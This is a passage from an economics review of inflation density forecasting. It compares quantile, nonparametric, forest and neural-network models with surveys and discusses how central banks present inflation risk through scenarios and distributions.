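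A drifting quantile model may also have adjusted slowly. In the earlier numerical example, the 95th percentile started at 4.0%, the filter's variance was 0.04 and σ was 0.1. If inflation then jumps to 8% and stays there, the estimate rises by about 0.36 points in the first quarter and by slightly less in each later one, reaching 6.8% after two years. Inflation would have exceeded the estimated 95th percentile for eight quarters in a row. A dynamic horseshoe prior, or another prior that lets the steps grow, would speed up the adjustment, but how much depends on how quickly the estimated step size increases.

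Models that discount old data were also at a disadvantage because they give little weight to the 1970s, the most useful precedent for 2021. With a forgetting factor of 0.99 per quarter, an observation from early 1975 has 16% of full weight in early 2021, and with a factor of 0.95 it has less than 0.01%. A model with fixed coefficients and a long sample gives the 1970s full weight, which was a drawback in the 1990s but an advantage in 2021.

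### Density tests with the surge in the sample

Few studies have tested drifting quantile models on data from after 2020. The studies by Pfarrhofer and by Korobilis and colleagues used data that end in 2020 or earlier. The clearest later evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who were mainly testing distribution regression. In their crisis quarters, the drifting quantile regression's CRPS was 8 to 16% higher than UC-SV's for both headline and core inflation, one and four quarters ahead.

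A time-varying quantile regression with eight predictors forecast worse than a model that uses only past inflation, in the periods when skewed risks should have mattered most. But the scores combine two crises of opposite kinds, and they don't show how a quantile model without predictors would have done. The regression may have done worse because eight drifting coefficients per percentile are too many.

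Two other tests of density forecasts used flexible models that estimate the distribution in different ways. Todd Clark, Florian Huber, Gary Koop and Massimiliano Marcellino forecast US consumer prices with a Bayesian nonparametric model, which does not fix the form of the relationship between inflation and its predictors in advance. The model uses a Gaussian process to fit a smooth curve or surface to that relationship. It describes the errors with a mixture of normal distributions, with the number of components estimated from the data, so the errors can be skewed or have fat tails.

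They found substantial gains in accuracy, both for the whole distribution and in the left tail, and most came from the flexible mean rather than the flexible errors. This partly supports the symmetric-model objection, because it suggests that getting the centre right matters more than getting the shape of the errors right. The first version of the paper dates from early 2022, so it could include only the beginning of the surge.

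Michele Lenza, Inès Moutachaker and Joan Paredes forecast euro-area inflation with a quantile regression forest in a 2023 paper. A forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts past months into groups with similar values of the predictors. To make a forecast, the method finds the current month's group in each tree and collects the inflation rates that followed the past months in those groups. The distribution of these rates is the forecast, so its percentiles cannot cross.

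The forest was competitive with good linear models and with survey forecasts for both headline and core inflation. Its medians were close to the European Central Bank's point forecasts, and both differed from linear models in similar ways. However, a forest that forecasts the level of inflation cannot give any probability to a rate higher than any in its training data, so one trained on euro-area data from before 2021 could not have forecast the double-digit rates of 2022.

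### Thai inflation

Most of this research covers the United States and Europe. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn (2025), in *Forecasting Thai inflation from univariate Bayesian regression*, tested UC-SV and a set of Bayesian regressions on monthly Thai inflation, with forecasts from September 2006 to April 2024. They report separate results for December 2019 to May 2023, which covers the pandemic and most of the surge. The regressions use two lags of inflation alone, about 20 predictors, or 56 predictors. They are estimated with several shrinkage priors and separately for each forecast horizon. The benchmark has two lags and an almost flat prior.

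The study tests both point and density forecasts. The table gives a density score, CRPS with extra weight on both tails, relative to the benchmark.

| Relative tail-weighted CRPS | 1 month, all dates | 4 months, all dates | 1 month, pandemic window | 4 months, pandemic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC-SV | 4.33 | 2.63 | 2.68 | 1.82 |
| Horseshoe prior, two lags | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Horseshoe prior, 20 predictors | 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
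| Horseshoe prior, 56 predictors | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

UC-SV's tail-weighted CRPS is four times the benchmark's, even though its root mean squared error one month ahead was 11% lower. Since its point forecasts are better, the width of its forecast distribution must be badly wrong. If inflation were normal and the benchmark about right, UC-SV's standard deviation would have to be about seven times too large. An error of that size, in a model that has done well on many other series, probably comes from how it was set up.

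The results on changing volatility need similar caution. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Arwatchanakarn found that adding stochastic volatility to the regressions usually worsened their log scores, and suggest that Thai inflation is too stable to need it. But in one of their examples, a regression with a horseshoe prior had a cumulative log score of 1.6 by January 2011 without stochastic volatility and −1,070 with it. The gap is about 20 a month, so in a typical month the version with stochastic volatility gave the outcome a density several hundred million times lower. Overfitting does not normally lower scores that much, so a numerical fault is more likely.

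The gains from large models also look implausibly big. With 56 predictors, the horseshoe model's point error one month ahead was 84% smaller than the benchmark's, a far bigger gain than any in the US or euro-area studies. The predictors include prices of food, drinks and energy, which are parts of the consumer price index, so the regressions may have used some information from the month being forecast. At four months, the same model's density forecasts were 24% worse than the benchmark's over the full period, though 26% better in the pandemic window. The safest finding is that, with only two lags, shrinkage made almost no difference to the density forecasts in normal times or in the surge.

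### Machine learning and professional forecasters

Surveys of professional forecasters are the other main rival, and most tests against them score only the point forecast. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, compared machine-learning models with the median of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The test for consumer price inflation one quarter ahead runs from 2007 to the second quarter of 2024, excluding 2020. The benchmark is an autoregression with four lags.

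Before the pandemic, most models could not improve on the survey. The exception was a hemisphere neural network, which adds up the contributions of separate blocks for long-run expectations, short-run expectations, economic slack and commodity prices. It matched the survey's average accuracy and was more reliable, with a Sortino ratio of 2.0 against the survey's 1.2. This ratio divides a model's average gain over the benchmark by the typical size of its losses, counting quarters without a loss as zero, so a model that occasionally fails badly gets a low ratio.

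After 2021 almost all forecasts became less accurate, including those of professional forecasters, and only the neural network still beat the autoregression on average. Goulet Coulombe attributes the autoregression's strength to its long sample. Because its data included the 1970s, it predicted that high inflation would persist, which was correct this time.

The network's result is based on 14 quarters, and Goulet Coulombe also developed the network. The test evaluated point forecasts, so it provides little evidence of how well any of these models measured the risk of 8% inflation.

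A second part of the paper does score densities, but it pools five US variables (GDP growth, unemployment, inflation, share returns and housing starts). The horizons are one and four quarters, and the evaluation periods start in 2007 and end in 2019 or 2022. The table gives the average percentage gain over an autoregression.

| Average gain over an autoregression | Point forecasts (root mean squared error) | Density forecasts (log score) |
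|---|---|---|
| Hemisphere neural network | 11.8% | 17.1% |
| Bayesian regression trees | 10.6% | −47.7% |
| Linear regression | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| DeepAR, a recurrent neural network | 3.8% | −99.7% |

The percentages for log scores are hard to interpret, because changing a variable's units shifts its log score by a constant and so changes the percentage, but the ordering is still useful. Regression trees were almost the best point forecasters but gave far worse densities than a simple autoregression, mostly because of a few extreme failures. Accurate point forecasts are therefore poor evidence that a model's distribution is reliable. Goulet Coulombe credits the hemisphere network's better densities to the way it forecasts volatility from leading indicators, whereas GARCH and stochastic volatility models widen their distributions only after large errors.

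Professional forecasters also give probabilities, so their densities can be compared with those from models. The European Central Bank (ECB) asks participants in its quarterly survey for a full distribution of future inflation. Banque de France economists use the individual one-year distributions to measure uncertainty, adjusting for its tendency to vary with the level of the forecast. Their figures up to the end of 2025 show unusually high uncertainty about inflation and growth at the same time.

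### How central banks now present inflation risk

Central banks use forecast distributions more in their internal work than in what they publish. Slides in the ECB's *Central banking models in times of uncertainty* (2026) list predictive densities from forecasting models among the uses of the bank's models, alongside sensitivity analysis, an assessment of the balance of risks, and scenarios. Scenarios are the most prominent part of the published risk assessment. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) set out adverse, severe and milder scenarios for energy prices and their economic effects, and state that staff assign no probabilities to these scenarios.

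The June projections therefore show what would happen to inflation if energy prices rose sharply, but not how likely that is. In slides from July 2026, the ECB (2026) plotted the energy scenarios next to percentiles from option prices, so readers can judge how extreme each scenario is for oil and gas. But these percentiles are for energy prices, not inflation, and option prices include a premium for bearing risk.

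The Federal Reserve publishes each rate-setter's judgement of whether the risks to inflation are broadly balanced or weighted to the upside or downside, as Carriero and colleagues describe. These judgements give the direction of the skew but not its size. The Bank of England still uses a fan chart.

Some researchers want to combine scenarios and distributions again. *Looking beyond the baseline* (Zimic, 2026), an ECB blog post from November, presents scenario synthesis as a way to assess risks. In the form that Tobias Adrian, Domenico Giannone, Matteo Luciani and Mike West proposed in 2025, the method finds the weights on a set of scenarios that best reproduce a statistical model's forecast distribution. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance of inflation above 4%. If only the adverse scenario allows such rates, and half of its own distribution lies above 4%, it needs a weight of about 20%.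 Because the weights depend on the model's upper tail, an error in the 95th percentile would pass directly into the probability that the public sees.
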